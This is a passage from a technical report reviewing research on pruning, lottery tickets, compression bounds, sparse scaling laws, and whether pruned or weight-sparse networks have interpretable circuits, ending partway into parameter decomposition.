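Liu and colleagues traced the conflict over unstructured pruning partly to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They removed 95% of VGG-16's weights and compared the ticket with a network that had the same mask but new starting weights. At a low learning rate, the ticket scored 92.6% and the other network 91.8%. At the usual higher rate, they scored 93.2% and 93.1%. The ticket had a clear advantage only at the low rate, where both networks performed worse.

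Frankle and Carbin replied that initialization matters when a network is sparse enough. They agreed that VGG-19 could lose 80% of its weights and still train well from new initial values. When they removed more, only tickets kept their accuracy, with as few as 1.5% of the weights left, although this required raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training. The ranges in the previous table support this reply.

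### What a winning ticket contains

Later work suggests that a ticket is less of a lucky draw than its name implies. Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, found that a ticket learns almost the same function as the pruned network that supplied its mask. They compared it with other ways of training ResNet-50 with 80% of its weights missing:

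| Network | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dense | 76.8% |
| Ticket, rewound to early in training | 75.8% |
| Sparse from the start, with connections that move during training | 74.4% |
| Small dense network with about as many weights | 72.0% |
| Sparse from the start, with fixed connections | 70.6% |

The mask holds a lot of information from training. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found masks that made an untrained network identify 86% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. The remaining weights kept their starting values, so choosing which weights to delete can be a form of training. They also found that a ticket could train from different starting weights if those had the same signs as the originals.

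A mask normally fails with new starting weights. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (Adnan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Suppose a network has two interchangeable neurons. In the first training run, neuron 1 learns a useful feature, so the mask keeps it and deletes neuron 2. From another random start, neuron 2 might learn that feature instead, but the old mask would still delete it. Adnan and colleagues trained two dense networks, matched their neurons by activation, and rearranged the first network's mask to fit the second. The rearranged mask consistently did better than the original, especially at high sparsity, but it still needed weights from after the start of training.

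Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, examined small artificial networks and found that tickets preserve starting points close to the final representations of the features, with little interference between them. Retraining often placed the same features in different neurons, so tickets didn't preserve a fixed set of neurons.

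None of this has made lottery tickets a way to train networks with less computation. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) reports that researchers have found tickets in transformers by rewinding, but the search still requires training the network repeatedly. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (Arora and Teuscher, 2025) notes that the usual shortcuts, which score the weights before training, lose accuracy and fail basic checks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) quotes Frankle as saying he no longer thinks people should work on lottery tickets as a research area.

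### Changes that don't affect the loss

A ticket inherits its solution from a pruned network, so it doesn't explain why the dense network could lose so many weights. One explanation is that many changes to the weights have almost no effect on the loss. Optimal Brain Surgeon uses this when it removes a weight and adjusts the others to compensate.

The same idea applies to a model that adds up 1,000 weighted inputs. If it fits 100 training examples exactly, some version with at most 100 nonzero weights always fits them too, because the examples impose only 100 equations. With 900 examples, it would usually need 900 nonzero weights. The sparse version might do worse on new examples, but based on this arithmetic, networks trained on more data per weight should be harder to prune.

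It also suggests that training should need to explore only a few directions. Li and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* by writing the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where P is a fixed random table and training changes only the short list z. A digit-reading network with 199,210 weights reached 90% of its normal accuracy when z had about 750 entries. Hardly any of its weights were zero, yet those 750 numbers and the recipe for the random values describe it completely. So the loss can leave most directions free without the network being sparse.

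*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training only a large enough random subset of a pretrained language model's weights is sufficient for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. But the model may still depend on the weights that stay fixed, so this doesn't show that they can be removed.

### Why a wider network can be easier to train

A small network may be able to represent a solution that training can't find. The network that finds the larger of two numbers, from the start of this report, needs only one neuron. Suppose its inputs are always positive and its incoming weights start at random. Both weights will be negative one time in four. The neuron's value is then zero for every input, so the loss has no slope and training can't change anything. With ten neurons, the chance that all of them start this way is about one in a million. After training, most of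 the ten may be unnecessary.

Frankle and Carbin cite a proof by Du and colleagues that gradient descent reaches the lowest possible training loss in a two-layer ReLU network with enough neurons. The proof requires far more neurons than real networks have, and it covers only the training loss. A network can have a very low training loss and still do badly on new data.

If width mainly helps training, a small network trained from scratch should do worse than a large one pruned to the same size. This prediction holds for the sparse ResNet-50 above, but Liu and colleagues' small dense architectures trained well from scratch. Irregular sparse networks seem to be harder to train that way.

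Part of their difficulty comes from how their starting weights are set. Engineers usually draw a neuron's starting weights with variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs, so that signals keep about the same size from layer to layer. If a neuron has 100 inputs and a mask removes 95, the variance of its signal falls to a twentieth. After three such layers, it is 1/8,000 of what it should be. Evci and colleagues corrected this by counting only the remaining inputs in n. At 98% sparsity, the correction raised a digit-recognition network's accuracy from 11% to 90%. It made no difference to ResNet-50, which already rescales its signals.

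Sparse networks also do better if their connections can change during training. Evci and colleagues report that a sparse network trained this way, using a method called RigL, can match a dense one if it trains for five times as many steps. This suggests that training benefits from trying many connections but doesn't need them all at once.

### Layers that only tidy up

Some networks may be deeper than their task requires. In 2023 Masarczyk and colleagues described a "tunnel effect" in image classifiers. The early layers separate the classes well enough for a linear probe to tell them apart, and the later layers, called the tunnel, mostly compress the result. The team placed the start of the tunnel at the first layer where a probe gets at least 95% of the full network's accuracy.

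That test requires a fully trained network. Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026), in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, look for the tunnel earlier, by measuring for each layer

(variance within classes) / (variance between classes)

Suppose a layer gives cats the values 1 and 3 and dogs the values 7 and 9. The variance is 1 within each class and 9 between the class averages, so their ratio is 0.11. A later layer that outputs 1.9 and 2.1 for cats and 7.9 and 8.1 for dogs has a ratio of about 0.001. The method labels a layer as part of the tunnel if its ratio has fallen since the first pass through the data. Once every layer's label has stayed the same for 15 passes, the method cuts off the tunnel, adds a simple output layer and continues training.

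| Network and pictures | Weights removed | Full accuracy | Shortened accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 35% | 62.5% | 63.7% |
| VGG11, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 77% | 57.3% | 58.2% |
| ResNet10, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 72% | 87.4% | 86.1% |
| ResNet10, 200 bird species (CUB) | 74% | 36.0% | 25.0% |

Across all tests, the method removed 35–94% of the weights, usually with little loss of accuracy. The failure on birds fits the idea that a small network needs all its layers for a hard task. However, the method kept more of VGG16's layers for pictures of clothes than for CIFAR-10, which fits the idea less well because clothes are easier to classify.

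All of these networks classify images. Language models have to predict many kinds of text, and Gromov and colleagues found that the models' loss rose steadily as they removed deep layers, so treating those layers as a tunnel would be risky.

### What a short description guarantees

A network that fits its training data and has a short description should also do well on similar new data. Suppose we choose a way of describing networks before looking at the data, and training then produces a network with a description of b bits. There are only 2ᵇ such descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them fits a large sample much better than it fits new data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

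new error ≤ training error + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of independent training examples. For 60,000 handwritten digits and δ = 0.05, the last term is:

| Description of the network | Bits | Largest gap between training and new error |
|---|---|---|
| 266,000 weights, 32 bits each | 8.5 million | 701 points |
| Pruned to 3.6%, 4 bits per weight, plus the mask | About 98,000 | 75 points |
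| 750 trained numbers, 4 bits each | 3,000 | 13 points |

The first bound is useless because an error can't exceed 100%. The second is very weak, given that the network's real error is about 2%. The last two rows also assume that 4 bits per number would be enough. This theorem therefore explains much about a network's success only if the network is extremely compressible relative to its data.

Language models have far more data. A model with 8 billion weights of 4 bits each takes 32 billion bits to describe. If it were trained on 15 trillion independent tokens, the gap would be at most 3 points. Tokens in a text aren't independent, but *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2024) accounts for this and obtains meaningful bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights.

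These bounds cover the average error at predicting text like the training text. They don't guarantee that a model can solve a new kind of maths problem or handle an unusual request. They apply to the compressed model, so they carry over to the original only if the two behave alike. They also assume that the model can be compressed, without explaining why.

### How much information a weight can hold

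If a model's weights hold a lot of information, there must be a point beyond which compression destroys some of it. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates how much information the weights can hold by training models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. A random string of 64 bits normally takes 64 bits to write down. If only 4 more bits are needed to identify the string with the trained model's predictions, the model has stored the other 60. The total amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

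Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used made-up biographies in *Physics of Language Models*, and found that models could store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At 3.6 bits each, 8 billion weights could hold

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 GB

The model takes up 16 GB with 16-bit weights and 4 GB with 4-bit weights. So 4-bit quantization would leave only a little spare room, and 3-bit quantization, at 3 GB, would leave too little. Removing 90% of the 16-bit weights, as ELSA does, leaves about 2.6 GB including the mask. These estimates agree reasonably well with the damage researchers see at those sizes.

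The agreement suggests that 3.6 GB is the limit, but doesn't prove it. The estimate is for models filled with random data, and a real language model may hold less, or hold information that could be lost without anyone noticing. Its useful abilities may also take up much less room than memorised text. However, a compression method can do damage well before it reaches the limit. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded weights to 4 bits, the models kept only about 0.7 of their original 2 bits of knowledge per weight, although 4 bits should have been more than enough to hold both.

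### Scaling laws for sparse and rounded weights

Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its size and its training data. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) uses one for sparse language models:

loss = A × F(S) × N^−α + B × D^−β + E

Here N is the number of nonzero weights, D is the number of training tokens, and S is the sparsity. F(S) is 1 for a dense model, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. For example, if F(S) is 0.8 and α is 0.34, a sparse model does as well as a dense one with 1.9 times as many nonzero weights.

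In this law, the best model size grows with computing power at the same rate whether the model is sparse or dense, so sparsity saves the same factor at every scale. But this follows from the form of the equation, in which F(S) only multiplies the size term, so it is only as reliable as that form.

A mixture of experts is also called "sparse" because it uses only some of its weights for each token. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that more sparsity of this kind lowered the loss at every computing budget it tested and raised the best total number of weights. That supports having many weights available, even if the model uses few of them for each token.

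According to *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025), Kumar and colleagues found that a model trained in low precision behaves like a smaller model in high precision. Suppose a model with 10 billion 4-bit weights performs as well as one with 9 billion 16-bit weights. Its weights take up 5 GB, which would hold only 2.5 billion 16-bit weights, so low precision makes much better use of the memory.

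Rounding the weights after training is riskier. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Kumar and colleagues found that it does more damage to models trained on more data per weight. Past a certain point, extra training data made the rounded model worse, even though the unrounded model kept improving. We would expect this if more data leaves fewer weights that can change without hurting performance. However, they only tested models with fewer than 2 billion weights.

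Meta's models fit the same pattern. LLaMA-3-8B lost more from pruning than LLaMA-2-7B, and it had trained on about 1,900 tokens per weight, compared with about 290 for LLaMA-2-7B. If the pattern holds, small models trained on huge amounts of text, which are popular because they are cheap to run, will be among the hardest to shrink further.

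## Is a network with fewer weights easier to understand?

Pruning a network after training doesn't seem to make it easier to understand, even when it removes 90% of the weights. Training a network from the start with nearly all its weights at zero does seem to help. Some circuits in such networks have so few connections that a person can draw all the connections. But these networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense networks of similar ability, so researchers have only built small ones.

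### Circuits in a pruned image classifier

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in 2019 Jonathan Frankle and David Bau examined individual units in pruned image classifiers and found them no easier to interpret. Pruning might still simplify how the units work together, so Zhang compared whole circuits.

The network was DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights, mainly with a pruning method called Wanda, then trained the remaining weights to restore accuracy. Accuracy stayed within a few points of the original 83.7% when 70% of the weights were removed, but fell to about 62% when 90% were. Further training changes even an unpruned network, so Zhang also gave the same training to an unpruned copy, the finetuned dense control. Any difference between this control and the original can't be due to pruning.

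For each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator", Zhang searched for a small set of nodes that could reproduce the network's yes-or-no decision about that class while every other node stayed at its average value. The network had 74,160 nodes, each usually one neuron or one entry of a vector.

A circuit can look small only because switching off other nodes amplifies the ones that remain. Transformers rescale their vectors between steps by dividing them by their size. In a vector of size 10, a useful entry of 1 becomes 0.1. If an experimenter switches off most of the other entries and the size falls to 2, the useful entry becomes 0.5, five times stronger than in the real network. A few nodes can then make up for the missing ones. Zhang prevented this by never dividing by less than the full network would.

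A circuit can also be smaller because it is a worse copy of the network. Zhang measured how well a circuit matched its network with

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a network labels 10 pictures out of 100 "alligator", a circuit that never gives that label agrees with it on 90. Chance agreement is also 90%, so κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0. For each class, Zhang trimmed every network's circuit to the smallest size that reached the same κ, which averaged 0.69 across classes.

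| Measure | Original | Finetuned, unpruned | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity gap of the weights | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Circuit size, share of all nodes | 15.0% | – | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Circuit's share of the surviving weights | 22.8% | – | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Nodes shared by nearly all circuits, relative to circuit size | 0.177 | – | 0.184 | 0.197 |
| How well key neurons separate a class (0.5 is chance) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |

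The modularity gap measures how cleanly the weights divide the neurons into groups. Suppose a network has two groups, each with 20% of its connection strength going outside the group, for a total of 0.4. If the total is 1.0 after shuffling the weights, the gap is the difference, 0.6. Pruning doubled the gap at 70% sparsity and nearly quadrupled it at 90%, so someone who looked only at the weights would conclude that the network had become much simpler.

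Circuits were larger in the pruned networks. The original network's circuits had about 11,000 nodes on average. In four networks pruned with Wanda, the circuits' share of all nodes was 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points higher. Finetuning accounted for some of this increase. In a separate comparison, circuits in a copy that was finetuned but not pruned were 0.24 points larger than the original's, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58 points. Magnitude pruning increased circuit size by 2.12 points.

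The pruned circuits contained far fewer weights, about a third as many at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%. But pruning removed weights throughout the network, and the circuits held at least as large a share of the remaining weights as before. If each of 100 neurons connects to all of another 100, removing 90% of the connections leaves 1,000 of the 10,000, but a reader still has to make sense of 200 neurons.

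The neurons in the 70% pruned network separate classes slightly better than those in the control, which was finetuned without pruning and scored 0.773. Both networks score lower than the original, so without the control, the drop would suggest that pruning made the neurons harder to interpret. On a second network, DeiT-B, pruning lowered the score relative to the control, so there is no good evidence that pruning makes neurons easier to interpret in general.

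Some of the extra circuit size may come from how Zhang switched nodes off, which was to hold them at their average values. With a random 10% of nodes held this way, the original network kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% pruned networks kept about half, and the 90% pruned ones kept almost none. Pruned networks might therefore need larger circuits to stay accurate in the test. When Zhang instead used each node's value on other pictures, a 70% pruned network still had larger circuits than the original, but a 90% pruned one no longer clearly did. Sorting the training pictures by class also changed the result, increasing the gap between one 90% pruned network and the original from 1.46 points to 6.1 on 20 classes. I wouldn't rely much on the finding that pruned circuits are slightly larger, but no setting Zhang tried made them clearly smaller.

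### Do the circuits find anything real?

If a circuit contains what a class depends on, damage to that circuit should explain why pruning hurts the class. Zhang tested this by pruning the original network to 70% without further training, then putting back only the missing weights inside one class's circuit. Pruning reduced accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring those weights brought it back to 92%.

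Across all 100 classes, restoring a class's own circuit reversed 93% of the damage from Wanda, measured by the probability the network assigned to the right class. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits, or between random nodes, reversed at most 42%. In a stricter comparison, Zhang matched the other weights to the circuit's weights by layer and Wanda score. Restoring the circuit's weights reversed 94% of the damage, while restoring the matched weights reversed 8%.

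So circuits from the dense network can help explain what pruning breaks. Classes with larger circuits also tended to lose more accuracy at 90% sparsity, although the correlation was moderate, at about 0.4. Measuring circuit size before pruning could help someone predict which abilities are at risk.

### Features in pruned language models

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study three small language models, Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. It trains one SAE on the original model's activations and another on the pruned model's. It counts a feature as surviving if a latent in one SAE and a latent in the other are each other's closest match and their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

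After Wanda pruned 30% of each model's weights, 67% of Gemma 3's features and 79% of Gemma 2's survived. Surprisingly, rare features survived much better than common ones. When magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived but only 15% of the most common fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning destroys generic features and preserves specialised ones. If so, pruning would help researchers interpret a network.

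This conclusion has a serious problem, because the features may have matched only because the SAEs for the original and pruned models had the same starting values. When Borobia and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same model from different random starting values, only 1–4% of features matched. The pruned model's SAE therefore resembled the original SAE about twenty times more closely than a second SAE for the original model did. They take this as proof that the matches are genuine, but shared starting values are a simpler explanation. The paper never says that the starting values were the same, but its use of random seed 0 as the reference for these comparisons suggests that they were.

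A shared start could also produce the result about rare features. Training moves a latent's direction mainly when the latent is active, so rare latents should stay closer to where they started. Suppose two latents start in the same direction, and each then moves by an angle θ in its own unrelated way. In a space with many dimensions, the cosine between them will be about

cos θ × cos θ

If each latent moves 40 degrees, their similarity is 0.59, and they don't count as a match. If each moves 20 degrees, it is 0.88, and they do. Rare latents would then "survive" whatever pruning did to the model. The restricted SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained show that latents can score well without moving far from random directions. Borobia and colleagues could test for this by training the pruned model's SAE from a different seed and seeing whether the matches disappear.

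Some results also suggest that something was wrong with the models or the tests. Borobia and colleagues measured a perplexity of 410 for the unpruned Gemma 2, whereas Lee and colleagues measured 13.16 on other text. Borobia and colleagues think the short passages they used may partly explain their high figure. They also write that Wanda consistently did better than magnitude pruning, but their table shows the opposite for Gemma 3 at 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity. At 20%, the perplexity was 286 with Wanda and 94 with magnitude pruning.

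They also found that features that survived pruning mattered no more to the model's output than features that didn't. They tested this by replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction, with one feature left out, and measuring how much the output changed. For the unpruned Gemma 3, the change was 0.695 for surviving features and 0.696 for the others. But that SAE missed 37% of the variance, so the reconstruction error may have caused nearly all of the change in both cases.

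### Using an old dictionary on a pruned model

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, avoided the problem of starting values by training no new SAEs. They took SAEs that other researchers had trained on dense models and checked how well they still worked after pruning. For Gemma 2 2B with half its weights removed, averaged over all layers, the results were:

| Test of the SAE | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
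|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.881 | 0.793 | 0.863 | 0.847 |
| Removing an unwanted association, such as gender with profession | 0.284 | 0.182 | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| Removing one concept without affecting others | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Pruning with Wanda made the SAE's reconstructions only slightly worse, but it made edits to a single concept about 27% less effective, which a check of reconstruction alone could easily miss. Gupte and colleagues write that scores on both editing tests stayed within 15–25% of the unpruned model's for Wanda and SparseGPT. In the middle layers, however, one of these scores fell by 39% with SparseGPT.

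Their theory is that the harm depends mainly on how much pruning changes each layer's output, a change SparseGPT is designed to minimise. Magnitude pruning ignores the layer's inputs, so it should do the most harm, and it did. SparseGPT should also do the least harm, but Wanda did better on most of the tests. The middle layers were harmed most even though pruning changed their own outputs least, presumably because errors from earlier layers reached them.

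In both studies, Wanda preserved more of a model's features than magnitude pruning did, and Gupte and colleagues' evidence for this is better. Their half-pruned Gemma 2 had a perplexity of 141 with SparseGPT and 212 with Wanda, both lower than that of Borobia and colleagues' unpruned Gemma 2, although the test texts may differ. Even 141 is very high for this model, so both studies are worth repeating on models that clearly still work. Neither study gives a good reason to think that pruning makes a language model easier to understand.

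### Training with almost every weight at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to predict Python code, and made their weights sparse so that the networks would be easier to understand. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number kept over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest networks. They also limited the activations, so that about one in four was nonzero in most parts of the network.

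A weight set to zero can become nonzero again during training. Suppose a neuron can keep two of its four weights, which are currently 0.9, 0.02, 0 and 0. If the next training step moves the third weight to 0.03, that weight is kept and the second is set to zero. Training can therefore find new solutions while the network has few connections, whereas ordinary pruning keeps only connections that formed when the network had many.

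Weight sparsity should also discourage superposition. Each neuron that reads a concept needs about 50 weights if the concept is spread over 50 entries of the residual stream, but only one if the concept has an entry to itself. Leo Gao argues in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that weight sparsity is a very straightforward way to be sure that the parts of a network have few interactions and no "interference weights", which connect unrelated features only because the features overlap.

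To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network had to choose between two possible next tokens. Each node had a switch, which either let its activation through or held it at its average over the training text. They then trained the switches to minimise

loss on the task + c × number of nodes switched on

where c sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. They compared the smallest circuits that reached the same loss, 0.15 for most experiments, which corresponds to giving the right answer a typical probability of 86%. The sparse network's circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than those of a dense network that predicted code equally well. When the researchers switched off only the circuit, the network did much worse on the task.

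Making a network sparser while keeping its total size fixed gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions. More training improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger, so a network that predicts better is not necessarily easier to understand.

### A circuit for closing quotation marks

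Python accepts strings in single or double quotes, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

- In the first MLP, one neuron detects whether a token opens a string with either kind of quote. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
- In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's value as the key and the second's as the value. It therefore attends to the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string.

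Suppose the opening quote has a key score of 5 and nine other tokens have scores of 0. Converting the scores to shares gives the opening quote 94% of the attention. If the second neuron's value is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote, the head outputs about 0.94 or −0.94, and the rest of the network uses the sign to determine which mark to write.

The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 presumably do something else, so the circuit doesn't fully explain even these four parts. Still, 41 connections are few enough for someone to check each one.

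### A mistake that the circuit predicted

Another circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages the result over all tokens so far. A second head outputs two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold.

An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so the circuit gets both right. But after 40 tokens, the nested list's average is only 0.05, and the circuit will treat it as a simple list. Extra opening brackets in a comment should cause the opposite mistake. If a simple list follows a comment containing two opening brackets, the average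 after 15 tokens is 3/15 = 0.2, and the circuit will write two closing brackets instead of one.

Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in their network. This is a good test of an explanation, because they had used the mechanism to predict how the network would fail on inputs outside the original task. Long lists also fooled dense networks of similar ability, which suggests that those networks may count brackets in a similar way, though different methods could share this weakness.

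The researchers' simplified diagram of the circuit has 7 nodes and 4 connections. The main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. They say it would probably be hard to trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

### How far to trust the small circuits

Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose these three because the circuits looked simple. The third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, was only partly readable. They say that circuits for more complicated tasks often spread a concept over several nodes, which also have other functions.

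Fewer connections also didn't make individual nodes simpler in every way. The researchers tested whether each node could work as an on-off switch with only two values, which was generally harder in networks with fewer nonzero weights. In the bracket circuit, for example, the size of one activation represents how deeply nested the list is, so an explanation has to cover that size as well as when the node is active.

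Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results but found evidence that the circuits don't reflect the network's true computations. According to Zhang, such circuits can follow rules the network doesn't use, exploit the rescaling step, or behave differently from the network on new inputs. Gao and colleagues chose circuits that got the right answers, while Zhang chose circuits that matched the network's own answers, including its mistakes. If a network is wrong 10% of the time, a circuit that is always right is a less accurate description of the network, even though it does the task better.

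Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their tests fall short of the strictest standard, under which one could replace each supposedly irrelevant activation with its value on any other input. They found this standard much harder to meet than one that replaces activations with their averages. The mistakes predicted from the bracket circuit are better evidence, because they occurred in the full network.

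### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe when a single weight matters in any text like the training text. They set one weight to zero, found where the network's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program that picks out those places. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' network, the program checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

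They tested each program by restoring the weight only where the program said it mattered. The score was

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_off − L₀)

where L₀ is the network's normal loss, L_off its loss without the weight, and L_f its loss with the weight restored only in those places. Suppose these are 2.0000, 2.0010 and 2.0002. The recovery is 1 − 0.0002/0.0010 = 80%. They also restored the weight everywhere else, which should recover very little. A weight passed if the first test recovered at least 75% and the second at most 25%. The program also couldn't pick out more than half of all positions.

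| Network | Passed on the text used to write the program | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse network (Python) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse network (simple stories) | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense network (simple stories) | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense (general text) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only nonzero weights in the MLPs. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse networks, which matches neither column. The second column shows the strictest test, because a weight had to pass reliably across ten new text samples.

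The fairest comparison is between Drori's two networks, which have the same architecture and learned from the same stories. The share of weights that are explained is still about six times as large in the sparse network as in the dense one. This may be partly because each weight in the sparse network matters more. Removing a single weight from a dense network often barely changes the loss, so the test has little to measure. This makes a dense network hard to understand one weight at a time, but it may still have readable structure at some other level.

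Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that most parameters in the sparse networks have an explanation if we count the zeros. I don't think the zeros should count. If they did, we could explain 99% of any network by adding 99 useless weights for each real one. Most of the weights that do something remained unexplained. The programs describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. But they can't describe anything that depends on meaning or on distant words, so the true share of explainable weights could be higher.

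One neuron in Gao and colleagues' network responds to numbers and has nine incoming weights. The researchers found that some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers, and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. Describing the neuron without its weights would leave out this difference.

### Why pruning and sparse training give different results

Zhang suggests that sparse training can organise a network's computation around having few connections, whereas pruning removes connections from a computation that a dense network has already organised. Image classifiers trained to form separate clusters of neurons also had smaller class circuits, which fits this idea. So does work on rewriting a trained language model's weights as sparse factors, since this creates new units instead of keeping the old ones. The most direct test would be to train Zhang's network with sparse weights from the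 start, which nobody has done yet.

The studies differ in other ways that could explain much of the gap:

- **How sparse the networks are.** A neuron in Zhang's network that reads 768 entries keeps about 77 inputs at 90% sparsity. In Gao and colleagues' sparsest networks, a neuron that reads 2,048 entries would keep only a few. Pruning a trained network that far would almost certainly destroy it.
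- **How hard the tasks are.** Matching a quotation mark requires one fact about one earlier token. Recognising an alligator in any pose, among 1,000 classes, probably has no solution with 12 nodes.
- **What the researchers counted.** The 16-fold difference is in connections. Zhang's pruned circuits also looked 3 to 9 times smaller in weights, but they were no smaller in nodes. The quotation circuit is tiny by either measure, so counting can't explain everything, but it may inflate the average.

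*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) treats sparsity level as a factor that can affect claims about circuits, and trains three copies of a network at each of several levels. More experiments like this on a single task would help separate these explanations.

At present, we can infer little about how readable a network is from how many of its weights are zero, so we shouldn't expect a pruned language model to be easier to understand than the original.

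### Reading a dense model through a sparse one

Sparse training takes too much computation to be practical for large models. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of similar ability, both to train and to run. In an appendix, they explain why better software won't fully solve this. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its other circuits, which can skip scattered zeros more easily. A program that uses those circuits has to skip about 94% of the work to match the speed of dense multiplication. Training also has to calculate changes for the weights that are zero, because any of them might become nonzero again.

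The researchers therefore tried to use a sparse network to explain a dense one that already existed. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with "bridges" that translate between their activations:

h_sparse ≈ f(h_dense)
h_dense ≈ g(h_sparse)

Training penalised errors in these translations. It also ran the first few layers of one network, translated the result, and ran the remaining layers of the other on it, requiring the final output to stay close to the dense network's. Without this requirement, the sparse network might hold the same information as the dense one but process it differently.

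Because g is linear, changing one readable channel of the sparse network corresponds to adding a particular vector to the dense network's activations. In a four-layer test, Gao and colleagues found the channel that recorded the type of quotation mark. They showed the dense network a string that began with a double quote and added the vector that should mean "single quote". The probability that the network would close the string with a single quote rose steeply. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, also worked, but less well.

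This steering result is promising, but it shows only that later layers of the dense network respond to the translated direction. It doesn't show that they use the same circuit as the sparse network. The researchers call these results preliminary, and each of the two examples involved a single channel that they chose by hand.

Researchers who use a bridge also still need the compute to train the sparse network. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a limit in 2026. Gao and colleagues hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. They also suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow kind of behaviour that matters for safety, such as deception or refusal, which would take less compute. Even then, they expect the circuits for complex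 behaviour to be very large, and people may need other AI systems to help read them.

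## Can a trained network be rewritten in a form that people can read?

Training with sparse weights produces a new, more readable network instead of making an existing one readable. Several groups have tried to rewrite trained networks in other forms, such as a sum of simpler weight tables, a decision tree, a logic circuit or a short program, while preserving their function. So far, the results have been fully readable only for small networks and simple tasks. For language models, the new forms have thousands of parts and match the original only approximately.

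### Splitting the weights by what they do

Most weights in a dense network take part in more than one computation. Parameter decomposition tries to separate these computations by writing the weights as a sum of components. For example, suppose a layer multiplies its two inputs by this table, where a bar separates the rows:

W = (2, 1 | 1, 2)

Suppose also that the inputs always lie along (1, 1) or (1, −1). Here are two ways to split the table:

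by column: (2, 0 | 1, 0) + (0, 1 | 0, 2)
by use: (1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5) + (0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5)

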